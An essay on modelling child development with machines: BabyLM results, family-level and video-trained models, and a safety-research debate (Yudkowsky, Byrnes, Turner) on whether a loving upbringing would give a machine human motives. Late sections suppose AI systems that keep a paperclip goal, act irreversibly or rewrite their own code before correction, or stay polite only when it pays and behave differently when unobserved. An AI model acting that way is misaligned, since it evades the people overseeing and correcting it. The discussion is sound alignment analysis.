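The organisers of the 2025 round trained reference models, called *baselines*, for each track. In the text-only tracks, the strongest baseline was GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. The table compares average scores on the language tasks.

| Track | Best new model | Its score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
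| 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Text and pictures | BitMar | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Interaction with a teacher | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |

Ten times as much text and a larger network raised GPT-BERT's best score by less than six points. Entrants most often tried a curriculum, which usually means giving the model easier text first, as adults do with children. But the most effective entries changed the network or what it was trained to predict. For example, AMLM-Hard-Decay hides the words that the model currently predicts least accurately, so that it trains on those most.

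The interaction track was the closest BabyLM has come to Turing's idea of educating a machine. In the winning entry, BLM, the student model continued a story and a version of Llama scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The student was then trained to earn higher scores. In the organisers' interactive baseline, a teacher corrected the student's text, and the student learned to prefer the corrected version to its own.

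Neither method helped much. The baseline with corrections scored 54.1, while a network of the same design that only read text scored 55.4. BLM did slightly better than the baseline with corrections but not as well as the best text-only models. Turing had pointed out that rewards alone carry little information, and a single score for a whole story has this weakness. Corrections carry more, but these came from a program editing a piece of text, whereas a parent answers a child who wants something and can see what the child is pointing at. The results are therefore evidence against these two ways of teaching a language model, but they provide little evidence about whether children need somebody to answer them.

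The fourth round is due to end with a workshop in Budapest in late October 2026. It adds a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. Choshen and colleagues have dropped the separate tracks for pictures and interaction because too few people entered them and the entries did not beat simpler methods. Entrants may still use a teacher or pictures, but the teacher's words count towards the limit.

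### Training on one family at a time

BabyLM models are trained on a mixture that no child has heard. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) instead trained a separate model on the BabyView transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families. The data per family ranged from about 1,000 to about 725,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Feng and colleagues used four tests. Zorro is a grammar test like BLiMP, with simpler words. The word-similarity test measures how closely the model's judgements of related words correlate with people's, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect match. COMPS tests inherited properties. For example, after learning that a "wug" is a kind of robin, a model should find it more likely that a wug has feathers than gills. The fourth test is EWoK. The researchers removed every item containing a word that never occurs in the transcripts, so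 unfamiliar words could not explain a low score. These are the results for one of their networks, a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

| Training data | Tokens | Grammar | Word similarity | Inherited properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| The largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
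| 20 families, cut to about that size | 734,000 | 56.6% | 0.04 | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| 20 families, everything | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

With more data, the models improve at grammar but still score at chance on knowledge of the world. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may not contain enough information about the wider world, which children might get from books and outings. Another likely reason is that people rarely mention what everyone present can see. A parent has no need to tell a toddler that a dropped cup falls, because the toddler has seen it happen. A model that reads only the transcript of their talk therefore doesn't get this information.

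None of these models was trained on as much language as a child hears. Even the recordings from all 20 families together contain less than a third of the smaller BabyLM budget, because the cameras captured only a small part of each childhood. When Feng and colleagues trained models on up to 200 million tokens of child-caregiver dialogues invented by GPT-4, scores rose on all four tests. But GPT-4 was trained on a large part of the internet, and its dialogues may pass on some of what it learned there.

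Models trained on similar amounts of talk from different families could differ by several points. Feng and colleagues took this as a sign that the quality of a home's language matters as well as the quantity. Feng and Frank's October 2026 follow-up makes that look less likely for grammar. For each of 16 children, they drew three samples of exactly 100,000 words from the child's data and trained a model on each sample from three random starts, making 144 models in all. Scores on the grammar test varied much less between children than between samples and starts for the same child.

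Most of what a model learned from its own family was vocabulary. Each model predicted new talk from its own child's home better than talk from other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. About 95 percent of this advantage came from the 6 percent of test words that were absent from the model's training data. These might be names, words for unusual objects or transcription errors. The similarities between homes were largely the same whether measured with the networks or with a simple program that counts which words follow which, looking back only four words. This suggests that the choice of home matters little for the first steps in grammar if a builder wants a typical learner, but it matters more for a copy of one child, since her words are those of her own household.

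Baby Scale also used parents' checklists of the words their children could say to test whether children said the words that the models predicted better at an earlier age. The two were somewhat related, but a word's frequency was a better predictor of the age at which children said it. So these models do not yet explain anything about the order in which children learn words beyond what word frequency already explains.

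### Words and pictures

A transcript leaves out what the words refer to, so a natural next step is to give the learner the video as well. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of SAYCam recordings from one child. The network learned to match what somebody said with what the camera showed at that moment. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) credit this model with showing that a network can learn links between words and objects from one infant's natural input, but add that questions remain about how robust and general such learning is.

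Their own results give reason to doubt that it is general. Lin and colleagues first measured how well speech and pictures match in different collections. They used an existing network, trained on captioned pictures from the web, to score each utterance against what was visible at that moment, then scored randomly paired utterances and pictures the same way. The match is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap.

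They then trained two standard kinds of model on each collection. CLIP+ learns to tell matching pairs of pictures and sentences from mismatched ones, and LLaVA learns to produce the words that go with a picture. Each test question had two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 percent. The questions covered nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, using words from each model's training data.

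| Training data | Match between words and pictures | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView (infants' head cameras) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D (adults' head cameras) | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| HowTo (instructional videos) | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| COCO-MC (captioned photographs) | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Both models trained on 863 hours of BabyView stayed near chance. The problem is that these learning methods assume speech describes the current picture, as a caption describes its photograph. A mother who asks "Where's your cup?" is probably looking for a cup that is not in view. At other times she talks about lunch while her daughter looks at the dog.

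To test whether poor matching causes low scores, Lin and colleagues reassigned more and more of the captions in COCO-MC to the wrong photographs. CLIP+ fell from 66.5 percent with correct captions to 64.6 with half of them shuffled, 61.2 with three-quarters shuffled and 48.8 with all of them shuffled. The photographs and captions themselves stayed the same, so matching matters. But even with three-quarters of the captions shuffled, the model still learned something and did better than with the infants' videos. Either the match in BabyView is worse than in those shuffled captions, or something else also makes the videos hard to learn from, such as the length of the utterances, which average five words compared with ten in the captions. The measure of matching may also underestimate how well the speech fits the video, because a network trained on web photographs could fail to recognise a blurred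 cup at the edge of a baby's view. Lin and colleagues also tried other measures, including one based on written descriptions of the video.

After training on pictures and words together, the parts of the models that handle pictures generally did no better on vision tests than before, and often did worse. These results don't support the view, often held by psychologists, that hearing "dog" while looking at dogs helps a child form the category. But the models may have failed to benefit because they had hardly learned which words went with which pictures.

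Lin and colleagues list what might be missing, such as memory for things people mentioned a minute ago, attention to part of a scene, and the use of gaze and pointing to work out what a speaker means. None of these is a confirmed cause. Children born blind learn to talk without seeing the objects people name, so learning to talk cannot require a close match between speech and sight. Lin and colleagues have turned the problem into an open competition in which entrants may use only BabyView data.

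### A model that learns to see

Learning to see from the same recordings has gone much better. The Zero-shot World Model, from April 2026, is the network that Aw and colleagues trained on BabyView to predict one video frame from another 150 to 450 milliseconds away. It gets no sound, words or labels. "Zero-shot" means it does a task without any training or examples for that task.

Each frame is 256 pixels wide and 256 high, and the program cuts it into 1,024 small square patches. The network receives the whole first frame, *f*₁, and a random 10 percent of the patches of the second frame, *f*₂, which is about a hundred patches. It then has to predict the whole second frame:

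*f̂*₂ = Ψ(*f*₁, visible patches of *f*₂).

Ψ (psi) is the network. Training adjusts its connections to minimize the average squared difference between the prediction *f̂*₂ and the real frame *f*₂.

Suppose a child pushes a red cup to the left. The first frame shows the network what the whole cup looks like. The few visible patches of the second frame don't show enough to make out a cup, but one of them may contain part of the red handle in its new position. The network can predict the rest of the second frame only if it infers that the handle has moved and that the rest of the cup has moved with it. Training therefore tends to separate appearance, which comes from the first frame, from motion, which comes from the patches.

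This gives Aw and colleagues a way to question the network after training. They make a small change to its input and look at how the prediction changes:

| Step | In general | Finding the outline of the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb | Change one small part of the input | Move one patch of the cup slightly to the left, as if the cup had moved |
| Compare | Set the new prediction beside the one without the change | Measure how far each part of the picture has moved between the two |
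| Aggregate | Turn the differences into an answer | Keep every pixel that moved more than a set amount, and count those pixels as the object |

Other questions need other changes, and the answers can build on one another. The network first estimates how points move from one picture to another. The same estimate gives depth when the two pictures are taken from slightly different positions, like those of our two eyes, because nearby things shift more than distant ones. The compare step also uses this estimate to find objects.

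After training on all 868 hours of BabyView, the model could tell which of two points was farther away with more than 90 percent accuracy. It found objects about as well as some networks trained on large collections of human-labeled pictures, though not as well as the best of them. It also did nearly perfectly on most parts of a simple physics test, in which a hand moves an object and the model predicts what happens to the things that object touches or supports. The test is fairly easy to pass, because the model was shown where the hand would end up, and a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was.

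### What the ablations changed

Aw and colleagues then reduced the data to 132 hours from one child, which is less than two weeks at ten waking hours a day. The model did about as well on most tasks as it had with data from all 34 children. So for these tasks, a learner does not need to see many homes, just as Wood's chicks did not need to see many objects.

In another version, the network was trained on the child's videos only once, in the order she had experienced them. Networks often have trouble with this because new training can overwrite what they learned earlier, so engineers usually shuffle the data and go through it many times. Aw and colleagues shuffled the clips only within periods of five minutes, thirty minutes or a day. The results stayed about the same. Shuffling within a day might loosely correspond to what happens to memories during sleep, but the network's success with five-minute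 periods suggests that it does not depend on such a process.

Changing the learner hurt performance much more. In the standard version, the network is given all of the first frame and a tenth of the second. Aw and colleagues tried hiding 45 percent of each frame, which kept the total amount hidden the same, and also tried hiding 90 percent of each. Both versions did substantially worse. When motion is no longer concentrated in a few patches, moving one patch affects the prediction less, so the questions stop working well.

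The scores also depend on how answers are drawn from the model. The researchers combined each way of hiding patches with two ways of getting answers, their own and a simpler one that looks for similar features in the two pictures. Using their own method for both gave the best results on motion, depth and objects, and replacing either one lowered the scores on all three. V-JEPA2, a different network that predicts hidden parts of a video in a more abstract form, also did worse with the same videos. It came close to a perfect score in physics after training on its usual large collection, but not after training on BabyView.

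These experiments support the conclusion that, for this kind of vision, the recordings contain enough information and whether a network can use it depends on the learning rule. The language experiments do not support the same conclusion about words, because nobody has yet found a system that can learn them from the recordings.

The model still has large limitations. It doesn't learn word meanings because its input contains no words. It compares only two frames at a time, so it has nothing like object permanence, the expectation that a hidden thing still exists. When several things could happen next, it predicts a blurred average of them.

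Its timing may also be wrong. Its performance at judging depth reached most of its final level after 4.6 percent of the training, while finding objects took nearly 70 percent. If the whole run represents about 95 days of waking life, as Aw and colleagues estimate, those points fall at roughly 4 and 66 days. They warn against reading much into the order, because the tests differ in difficulty. Nobody has given babies the same tests, so we can't yet say whether the model's abilities appear at the same ages as a child's.

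### A small scaffold, or engineers in place of evolution?

Aw and colleagues argue that their model challenges the idea that babies need a lot of inborn knowledge about objects. They treat the network's design, the learning rule and the programs that query the network as fixed, and the network's connections as learned. In their view, the fixed part is short enough to fit into a genome, so evolution could have supplied something like it.

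A less generous interpretation is that some of the knowledge came from the people who wrote the scaffold, who already knew what objects, depth and motion are and chose the parts that would work. The program that finds the cup contains no picture of a cup, but it treats whatever moves together as one thing. This is very close to a principle that Spelke attributes to babies, that objects hold together as they move. The principle looks like a method in the program and like knowledge in Spelke's theory, and Clark raised this difficulty of telling the two apart. Someone also has to decide when to ask the question, because without the outside program the network would only go on predicting frames.

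Aw and colleagues accept part of this. They write that any way of getting answers out of a network includes some kind of instruction, and that evolution may have found such instructions by search. On both interpretations, then, a short scaffold is enough for these tasks, and something had to find it. The interpretations differ on whether this scaffold resembles a baby's. The experiments cannot settle that, because a quite different scaffold might score just as well.

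The model also counts against innate knowledge only for the things it can do. Much of the evidence for inborn expectations concerns hidden objects, as in the drawbridge experiment and the one with chicks raised among objects that reappeared in the wrong place. Because the model lacks object permanence, it cannot show that the expectation that hidden objects persist is learnable. It does show that a learner can come to pick out separate, solid-looking things from a child's recordings without a stored description of any of them. McCarthy thought a blank slate would take a long time to do this, but he might reply that the model was not a blank slate.

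### Learning from another child's choices

Except for the BabyLM students with teachers, every learner in these experiments trained on text or on a recorded stream. The Zero-shot World Model had no more control over what it saw than the kitten in Held and Hein's gondola, but it learned to judge depth and the kitten did not. The kitten may have failed for some reason other than a lack of information, since it had to use depth to place its paws, whereas the model only has to identify which of two points is farther away.

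The model also received pictures that an active learner had already selected, because the children who wore the cameras turned towards things that interested them, picked them up and brought them closer. Aw and colleagues hope to build a version that chooses its own actions and to compare its choices with the children's head and hand movements. That version would need surroundings that respond to it, which the BabyView recordings cannot provide.

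## Would a human upbringing give a machine human motives?

To choose its own actions, the Zero-shot World Model would need a reason to prefer one over another. The present network only predicts video frames, so it has no motive to reach for a cup. A child has drives such as hunger from birth, and by age five she also wants her friends to like her and feels bad when her brother cries. If these later motives come from her upbringing, reproducing it in a machine will produce them along with her intelligence. But if they depend on something the newborn already has, a machine could grow up in the same family and become just as intelligent without caring about anyone in it.

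### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued for the second possibility in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title refers to a story about a television show in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain finds the lever that controls this, takes it back to his own ship, and it works there too, although he has left all the machinery behind. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to make an AI kind by giving it kind parents are making the same mistake. His argument has roughly five steps:

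1. Kind treatment affects a child because human genes build machinery that responds to it. We notice the treatment because it varies between families, and we overlook the machinery because it is always there.
2. A response that depends on the surroundings needs more machinery than one that doesn't. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs a way to grow the coat, a way to sense cold and a connection between the two.
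3. The machinery does not always copy what it receives. Children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into one with a proper grammar, and Soviet indoctrination did not produce selfless workers.
4. A machine has no such machinery unless its designers put it there.
5. Kind parents therefore would not make a machine kind. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still want that after a loving childhood.

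The first two steps are hard to dispute. Much depends on the learner, which Yudkowsky illustrates with the idea of sending a lizard to college. Gua, the chimpanzee who grew up with the Kelloggs' son, is a less extreme example. The examples in the third step are weaker, because linguists disagree about how much of a new language's grammar comes from children, and Soviet adults had many other reasons not to be selfless.

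The fourth step has held up least well. Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would have to write a machine's emotional responses "line by line". Neural networks now acquire most of their responses in training, and their designers often don't know what those responses are. A machine could therefore have emotional machinery that nobody designed. But this gives no reason to expect the specific machinery that makes a child become kind when treated well.

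Yudkowsky also argued that it would be easier to program a machine to be nice unconditionally than to make its niceness depend on its upbringing. That is plausible if the programmer has to invent both from scratch. But a builder who could copy the human mechanism might find niceness that depends on upbringing easier, despite its greater complexity, because there are billions of working examples.

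### Learning and steering

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and has tried to identify the machinery. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with random connections and learns everything it knows during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify. These include the innate drives, which determine what counts as reward, so that eating when hungry is good and pain is bad.

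Byrnes argues in *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!* (2026) that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from these drives. He gives several reasons. MuZero, a program that learns to play games by planning ahead and collecting rewards, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Byrnes also appeals to the philosophical principle that facts alone don't imply what anyone ought to do, and concludes that a cortex that only learned to predict its sensory input would have no goals.

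The MuZero example shows that a learner needs some reward, but not that it needs a social one. The rodent cells are better evidence for social drives, although Byrnes has to assume that people have similar cells. He also acknowledges that many researchers, probably including Tenenbaum, would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. If genes also put content into the cortex, some human motives might originate there, and a builder who copied only the drives would miss them.

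### How approval could become rewarding

If the cortex learns from scratch, it is hard to see how genes could make approval rewarding. A child's concepts are patterns of neural activity that form after birth, and nothing marks what each pattern represents. A circuit that her genes specified in advance therefore has no way to identify the pattern that means "my father is pleased with me".

To illustrate Byrnes's proposed solution, suppose the baby with the spoon is now two. She hands her father a spoon she has thrown and sees him look at her and smile.

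| What happens | What must be innate | What she has learned |
|---|---|---|
| She notices that somebody is looking at her | Crude detectors for faces, voices and eye contact | That it is her father |
| She senses how he feels | A reflex that turns her attention to him and away from her own body | That a smile goes with feeling pleased |
| His pleasure rewards her | A circuit that converts another person's pleasure into reward | That he is a friend and matters to her |
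| She wants to do it again | A rule that makes the thoughts just before a reward more attractive | That handing back a spoon pleases him |

The second step relies on a part of the girl's brain that has learned, from the many times she has been pleased, to predict her own pleasure from her thoughts about feelings. When her father catches her eye, the reflex briefly disconnects those thoughts from what her body is feeling, and they settle on how he seems to feel. The predictor then responds to his pleasure as it would to hers. A separate innate signal indicates that she is thinking about a person, so the circuit can distinguish his pleasure from hers.

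Byrnes describes the circuit in words, but it amounts roughly to

*r* = *c* · *f* · *a* · *p*,

where *r* is her reward and *c* is 1 if she is thinking about a person and 0 if she isn't. The value of *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *a* is how strongly the encounter arouses her, and *p* is how pleased the other person seems, with negative values for displeasure. Her father's frown gives a negative reward because *f* is positive and *p* is negative. An enemy's frown gives a positive one.

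The formula does not mention approval. But when her father looks at her, he is usually thinking about her, so his pleasure at that moment is mostly pleasure with her. Byrnes therefore thinks one circuit can produce both sympathy and a desire for approval. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) separates the circuit's rewards into four kinds.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about her |
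|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants the friend to be happy | Approval: she wants the friend to think well of her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the effects that approval might have. People can get a small reward by imagining how they look to someone they admire, and Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day. The girl could come to value honesty or baggy jeans because the people she looks up to value them. She might tidy her room even when nobody will find out, because imagined disapproval is unpleasant.

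A reader objected that a desire for approval can't explain how people first started punishing those who break harmless rules, because nobody would expect approval for punishing someone until punishment was a familiar sign of what people value. Byrnes replied that ordinary conflicts come first. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each is an obstacle to the other and may start to seem like an enemy. Everyone learns what anger looks like from such quarrels, and a person can later use anger to show which side she is on. He admits that he has not worked out how someone becomes an enemy.

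Byrnes is very confident about the division of the brain into two parts but much less confident about the social circuits, which he calls speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the neurons that would represent friends and enemies. But his proposal is specific enough to show how genes that contain no concept of a father could make a father's approval matter.

### Would the machine still need a childhood?

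In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised January 2026), Byrnes argues that a machine with a brain like ours needs both suitable social instincts and suitable life experience to end up caring about people. Its builders could choose any reward function, so to give it human social instincts they would first have to find out what human social drives compute. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion* describes this as a research programme, which would also have to explain how those drives lead to moral thought after a lifetime of learning.

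An exact copy of human motives might not be desirable. Sympathy makes people relieve suffering, but it also makes them look away from it, and the desire for approval can lead them to flatter others and avoid blame. Byrnes would consider weakening or removing spite. But in his account, we use our own feelings to recognise other people's, so a machine that had never felt spite might misread people who feel it.

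Byrnes thinks childhood matters less than many people expect. Parents can shape how a child behaves at home, but she may behave quite differently after years in another city. A machine that kept learning would also gradually settle into whatever suited its drives and environment. He qualifies this because people from different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect does lasting harm. An AI might also do something irreversible, or rewrite its own code, before later experience could correct it.

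Byrnes thinks that once the drives were in place, growing up in a loving family would probably work, a combination Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017. But it would be slow. Even if a machine ran a thousand times faster than a brain and could get twenty years of experience in about a week, 5,000 hours of live conversation would still take thirty weeks without a break. Several copies could save some of this time by talking to different people at once and pooling what they learned. Byrnes also hopes that a machine could learn mostly by watching people, perhaps in sped-up videos with labels showing whom it should admire.

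He supports this with the anthropologist David Lancy's finding that deliberate teaching is rare in most cultures. This is weak support, because a child nobody teaches still has people who smile back at her and answer when she cries. Byrnes's own circuit also suggests that videos would leave out approval, which depends on somebody thinking about the learner. Nobody in a recording is doing that, so a machine that grew up on videos might want people to be happy but care little about what they thought of it.

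### What the genome cannot point to

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, starts from the same problem of unlabelled concepts in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022). He points out that a trained network's concept of a tree is hard to find among its connections. A child's concept of death probably won't form at a predictable place in her brain either, so her genes can't simply include a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes her afraid. He infers that genes cannot directly specify many human values. Unlimited room in the genome wouldn't solve this, because the location of each concept would still be hard to predict.

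Genes may sometimes get around this by supplying examples. A crude innate detector might respond to anything that skitters like a spider. When it fires, the child will often be thinking about a spider, so her brain can learn to connect fear to that concept, wherever the concept has formed. Byrnes relies on this kind of learning throughout his account. It works less well for death, which has no simple appearance for a detector to pick out.

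Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, concluded that most values must form through experience. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives an example. When someone tells a joke and her friend smiles, her brain's reward centre responds. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and over time she develops a "shard", an influence on her decisions that favours friendship in similar situations. According to *Shard Theory*, a later comparison with psychology and neuroscience, the theory resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences that could make learned values less tied to particular situations.

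*The heritability of human values* criticises the theory on the basis of behaviour genetics. If everyone inherits the same few simple rewards, it is hard to explain why people's values differ partly for genetic reasons. But the rewards could differ in strength from person to person. In Byrnes's formula, a girl with a naturally higher *a* would respond more strongly to approval and might grow into a more conventional adult, even though her genes did not specify any conventions. A commenter on the same critique guesses that describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

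Byrnes and Turner therefore agree that simple innate rewards and experience produce values that no gene encodes. In the joke example, the friend's smile is already rewarding, and Byrnes's circuit is supposed to explain why. It is less clear whether the innate rewards have to be social. A baby gets food and warmth from people, so she might come to value people even if food and warmth were her only innate rewards. Byrnes would reply that a learned desire lasts only while it predicts reward, so a machine that valued people because they charged its battery would lose interest in them once it could charge itself.

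An experiment with people is some evidence against this reply. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reports that its psychologists found that people came to care more about someone whose joy they had learned to associate with a reward for themselves. The effect continued after the rewards stopped. But the participants already had human social drives, which may have sustained the caring once it began, and a laboratory experiment does not show that such a bond would last for years.

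### Motives from text

Language models are a harder case for the view that human-like motives require human-like drives. A model trained on a large amount of human writing can comfort someone who is upset, apologise for a mistake and object to cruelty, though it had no childhood and has no hypothalamus. Nobody wrote these responses line by line, which Yudkowsky expected programmers would have to do.

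Byrnes attributes this to how the models learn. A girl copies her father because she wants to, whereas training makes a model produce what a person would have written whether or not it wants anything. People with ordinary social drives wrote the training text, so a model can reproduce much of what those drives lead people to say without having the drives itself. Byrnes accepts that learning by imitation may make language models easier to direct, but he thinks it also limits them to roughly what people can already do. He therefore does not expect it to help with a machine that learns as a brain does. The limit is open to dispute, and language models no longer learn purely by imitation, because developers now also train them with rewards.

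The model learns human-like behaviour from a fixed record of how people behaved towards one another, not from an upbringing, and nobody has to treat it kindly during training. This is evidence against the claim that designers must build in each human-like response by hand, but it does not show that affection would make a machine affectionate. It is also unclear whether a model that talks like a considerate person has that person's motives or only their way of talking.

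### A machine without social drives

If a builder raised two otherwise identical machines in equally loving families but left the social drives out of one, Yudkowsky would expect that machine to keep its initial goals. Byrnes would expect it to understand people well, because it could still learn to predict them, and to be polite as long as politeness got it what it wanted. Disapproval in itself would not bother it. On Turner's account, its values would depend on its remaining rewards, so it might become attached to the people who supplied them. If it had also trained by imitating people, it might behave much like the other machine most of the time.

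To tell these predictions apart, the builder would have to see what the machines did when nobody could reward or punish them, and when helping somebody left the machines worse off. No experiment has raised machines among people and compared those that had social drives with those that didn't.

Byrnes sees sociopaths as a human version of the second machine. He suggests that their social rewards are very weak because encounters with other people hardly arouse them, while drives such as hunger have their normal strength. Their antisocial behaviour fits his theory but is weak evidence for it, because doctors diagnose the condition largely from that behaviour and because sociopaths may differ from other people in more than their social rewards.

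Animals raised in human families are also an imperfect test. Byrnes mentions wolves and chimpanzees that eventually injured somebody, but he presents these as familiar stories and cites no study. Chimpanzees also have strong social drives, so at most such cases show that affection does not replace one species' drives with another's.

The artificial chicks that Pak and colleagues raised are a closer match, since they had the right surroundings but the wrong drive, a reward for novelty. Most of them did not imprint, so the surroundings alone did not reliably give them a chick's motive. But their simple visual systems may also have contributed to the failure. Researchers could test the reward's role by rewarding the same artificial chicks for staying near whatever they had seen most. A similar experiment on approval would need people, or convincing simulations of them, who noticed what the machine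 did and were pleased or displeased with it.

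## Is reproducing a child's upbringing a well-defined research goal?

To compare machines that grew up with and without social drives, researchers would have to know whether either machine had grown up as a child does. A sceptic could say that this question has no answer, for four reasons:

1. Development has no natural starting point, so the line between the learner and the environment is arbitrary.
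2. People respond to the particular child in front of them, so a machine can never have a child's environment.
3. Chance makes learners turn out differently even if they start the same and grow up in the same surroundings, so there is no single outcome to reproduce.
4. Any description of a child or a home could include more detail, and nobody has agreed where to stop.

If the sceptic is right, two researchers could agree about everything that happened to a machine and everything it can do, but still disagree about whether it had a child's upbringing, and no further fact would settle their disagreement.

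### Answers to the sceptic

The choice of time zero is harmless as long as the descriptions of the learner and the environment both use it. For example, newborns prefer their mother's voice. One laboratory could start its machine at birth with this preference built in, while another could start when hearing begins and let its machine learn the preference from muffled speech. If both did this well, the two machines would be in the same state at birth and would behave the same way from then on. Errors occur when researchers mix starting points, for example by playing the prenatal speech to a machine that already has the preference.

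The environment depends on the learner. Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, describes a child and her surroundings as two coupled systems, each of which keeps changing the other. Two chess players also affect each other, but we can still describe how one of them plays by giving her reply to every position, even though her games differ from opponent to opponent. Likewise, a machine and a child have the same environment if the household would respond to both by the same rules, even if different things happen to them. The builder still has to find caregivers who would follow those rules with a machine. To get typical learners, the builder also has to pair initial states with homes in the combinations found in real families.

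Because of developmental noise, a builder should aim to reproduce the spread of outcomes that children show, not one particular outcome. Similarly, a casino that replaces a worn die expects the new one to land on each number equally often, not to repeat the old one's throws. The spread is harder to measure in children than in machines, because each child grows up only once, so it has to be measured across children with different genes and homes. A thousand copies of one machine in one simulated home should vary less than those children do, so a fair comparison also needs a variety of machines and homes.

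The level of detail is the hardest of the four problems. Dupoux suggests that there is no point in reproducing more than an infant can sense, or in more detail than she can perceive. We could extend this principle and leave out any detail that would not change the outcome enough to matter. For example, the colour of the kitchen curtains probably makes no difference to how a child learns to talk.

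But it is easy to guess wrong about which details matter. Dupoux mentions programs that find word boundaries in a perfect transcript of the speech sounds but fail badly on recordings of real speech. He also describes how parents exaggerate the differences between vowels when they talk to babies, which researchers had proposed makes speech easier to learn. Bogdan Ludusan and colleagues tested this idea in 2015 by running a word-finding program on real recordings. If anything, the program did slightly worse with speech to children than with speech to adults. Parents also pronounce each vowel less consistently when they talk to babies, which cancels the benefit. A description that gave only the average sound of each vowel would have supported the wrong conclusion.

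Researchers can find out which details matter for a machine by changing them, but this method is circular because the results apply to children only if the machine already resembles a child in the relevant way. It is probably best to start with cases where we know how children turned out, such as deaf children who were first exposed to a language late, and revise the machine until it matches them. This process of trial and error could fail, but the question of which details matter still has an answer.

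### A criterion of success

Each of these answers asks the builder to state something in advance: a starting point, a set of environments, a spread of outcomes and the size of difference that matters. Together they suggest a criterion. A machine reproduces a human learner if, for every environment in a stated class, its distribution of outcomes lies within a stated tolerance of the human distribution on stated measures. In symbols,

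*d*(*M*(*e*), *H*(*e*)) ≤ ε for every *e* in **E**.

Here **E** is the class of environments, and *e* is one of them. *M*(*e*) is the distribution of outcomes for machines that grow up in *e*, *H*(*e*) is the distribution for people, and ε (epsilon) is the tolerance. The distance *d* measures how far apart the two distributions are. A simple choice for *d* is the largest difference, across all possible scores, between the share of machines and the share of people at or below that score. If the measure is a pass-or-fail test, *d* is the difference between the two pass rates.

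The numbers in this example are invented. One laboratory has built machine A and another has built machine B. The measure is a grammar test that learners take after ten years with a language. In one environment, learners encounter the language from birth and take the test at age 10. In the other, they encounter no full language until age 6 and take the test at 16. The tolerance is 5 percentage points.

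| | Language from birth | Language from age 6 |
|---|---|---|
| People who pass | 95% | 40% |
| Copies of machine A that pass | 94% | 42% |
| Copies of machine B that pass | 96% | 95% |
| Distance between A and people | 1 point | 2 points |
| Distance between B and people | 1 point | 55 points |

Machine A learns grammar less easily as it gets older, and machine B does not. With an ordinary upbringing this makes no difference, because A learns its grammar before it slows down. Someone who tested the machines only after such an upbringing would conclude that both reproduce a human learner, although under the criterion only A does. This mistake could do harm, because anyone who trusted B would tell the parents of a deaf child that sign language can wait until she is 6.

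The example resembles Newport's study of deaf adults who learned American Sign Language at different ages, but it is difficult to carry out with machines. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) examines how age affects learning a second language and forgetting a first one. It leaves out learning a first language late, because simulating that would require training on something other than language. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), which covers models that learn from sound, also leaves it out. A model that learns only from text has no experience before its first word, whereas a deaf child who learns a first language late has already spent years looking, moving and playing. The machines in the example would need senses that work without language, such as the vision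 that Aw and colleagues' network acquired from BabyView.

A machine that faithfully reproduces a child's development must sometimes be insensitive to its surroundings. Dupoux points out that the amount of speech babies hear can differ more than tenfold between families, yet all babies begin to babble in well-formed syllables between about 6 and 10 months of age. If babies who heard a tenth as much speech took ten times as long, some would start at 6 months and others at 5 years. A machine that had to hear a fixed number of words before it babbled might match babies in talkative families but would babble too late in quiet ones.

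The tolerance should not be smaller than the uncertainty about people. Suppose that the 40 percent in the table came from only thirty people, the number that Newport tested in all. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to sampling, would be

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 percentage points. Nobody could then verify that machine A was within 5 points of the true figure, however many copies of it they ran. They could still reject machine B.

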